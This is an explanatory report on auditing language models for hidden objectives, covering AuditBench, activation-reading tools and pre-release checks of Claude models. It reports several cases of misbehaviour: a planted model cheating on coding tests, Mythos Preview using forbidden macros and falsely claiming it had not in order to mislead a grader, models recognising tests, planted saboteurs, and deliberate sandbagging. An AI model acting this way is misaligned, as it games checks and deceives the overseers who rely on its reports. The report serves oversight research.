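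The comparison between activation tools and black-box tools is not quite equal. The logit lens, SAE and oracle returned one fixed set of results from 50 general prompts, whereas the agent could give the automatic black-box tools a hint about what to try next. None of the activation tools compared the model with the original Llama, although it was available. AuditBench therefore measures how well an agent does without a reference model, and doesn't test the Activation Difference Lens or crosscoders as auditing tools.

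### Good evidence that agents fail to use

AuditBench tested each tool both on its own and when used by the agent. In one test, the researchers gave a language model all of a tool's output and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour counted how many of the outputs clearly pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

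One reason is that the agents didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the audits where they could make the model continue raw text, they never did. Automatic prompts solved this problem by automating most of the agents' work.

Tools can also distract an agent from something it would otherwise have found. With summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor, the agent identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone. But its successes with models that hide a concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries asked the model far fewer questions, and often used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, because it produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

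The failure most relevant to reading activations involves a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE produced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. A judge who knew about the cheating would recognise that feature as relevant, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. A blind investigator might likewise get less from the logit lens or weight comparison than those methods' scores suggest.

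The researchers suggest that tool design may matter less as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the study appeared.

### A misleading trace of the loss

How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. On average across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and supervised concealment, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations and KTO. For models trained on demonstrations and KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

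This difference can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the training data also differed. Supervised fine-tuning used only the cleaned-up answers, while KTO also used the confessions the model was supposed to avoid. The same problem affects the comparison in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, where a Llama model learned to exploit the held-out biases through direct preference optimisation, but did so less well after supervised fine-tuning on high-reward answers alone. There too, only the preference method included bad examples.

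In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the data led some models to finish an answer and then write an imaginary reply from the user. The researchers found this in 2,240 of 11,060 audit transcripts, and all but five of those came from KTO models. Someone sorting the models by loss could have relied on these replies and easily mistaken the result of a data error for an effect of the loss.

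The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. The clue would have failed on any KTO model trained on clean data. The researchers then repeated all the experiments.

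### Activation evidence before a release

Anthropic has also used activations to investigate models it was preparing to release, including Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, and in one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

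The researchers checked five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

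This case comes close to reading a production model's training from its activations. The NLA provided a hypothesis about the training data, which Anthropic could confirm only because it had the training records. The behaviour was obvious to anyone who saw the Russian answer, but its cause was not. The case also involved a fault rather than a concealed objective. NLA descriptions helped the researchers trace at least one other unusual behaviour to the training data.

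Activations can also help distinguish between two explanations for the same behaviour. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that, rather than trying to deceive the user. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, not during any earlier planning.

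The researchers checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graphs also showed that the model calculated its answer before using the tool and drew more on that answer than on the tool's result. Other causes may also have contributed, and the explanation may differ in other conversations, but two methods that work in different ways supported the same account.

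In a more worrying example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro during training in a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the NLA descriptions mentioned one and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic included the example in the model's system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

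### Signs that a model recognises a test

An audit based on behaviour is less informative if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for such recognition in Opus 4.6. They took 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as showing recognition if the description of any token referred to a test.

By this measure, Anthropic found signs of recognition in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai use. The model never mentioned a test in its answers to the destructive coding test. The measure is noisier than the Claude.ai figure suggests, since it also flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations, both of which turned out to be about designing evaluations.

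No one can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the measure moved as expected. On all six tests, steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests left the measure the same or lower on all eleven tests, although some of the differences were within the noise. The measure also missed clear cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it showed less recognition than the model's written reasoning did.

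An auditor can use these percentages to decide how much weight to give Opus 4.6's good behaviour, but not to determine what the model was trained to do, because recognising a test is not an objective.

### Why deployed models are harder

Researchers who plant an objective can check every guess against it. Nobody knows how many hidden objectives a production model has, so an audit that finds none may be right or may have missed some. The cases from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show that activations can produce useful leads, but because these cases were selected for their success, they can't show how often such leads are wrong. NLA descriptions contain many false details about the text, and similar errors about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

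Anthropic has also tested activation tools on unexpected behaviours that researchers didn't plant. Its CHIVE system finds such behaviours and tests possible explanations by editing the prompt. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the conversation. Predicting an edit's effect differs from naming a training objective, but both require the agent to form a correct hypothesis from activation evidence.

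Production models also learn from a wide variety of text and tasks. AuditBench warns that its narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than a model that develops concerning behaviour gradually during broad training. Varied training would also weaken the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens relies on.

Ordinary faults can hide a serious one in behavioural audits too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless versions. A researcher who didn't know which were which identified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 automatically generated conversations and no activation tools. But the automated summaries and scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the harmless versions also misbehaved, which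 obscured the evidence of sabotage in the averages. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and hidden sabotage would be harder to catch. In another audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

A production model often has no suitable model to compare it with. Comparing it with its pretrained version would show everything that later training changed, and the previous release may also differ in its pretraining. A developer can save a copy before each stage of training and compare the model before and after that stage. This narrows the search, but someone has to know which stage to suspect. Outside auditors usually don't have access to those copies or to the activations.

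Compute also limits what even the developer can examine. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Production audits often involve longer conversations, so the auditor has to choose which parts to examine before knowing where the evidence is.
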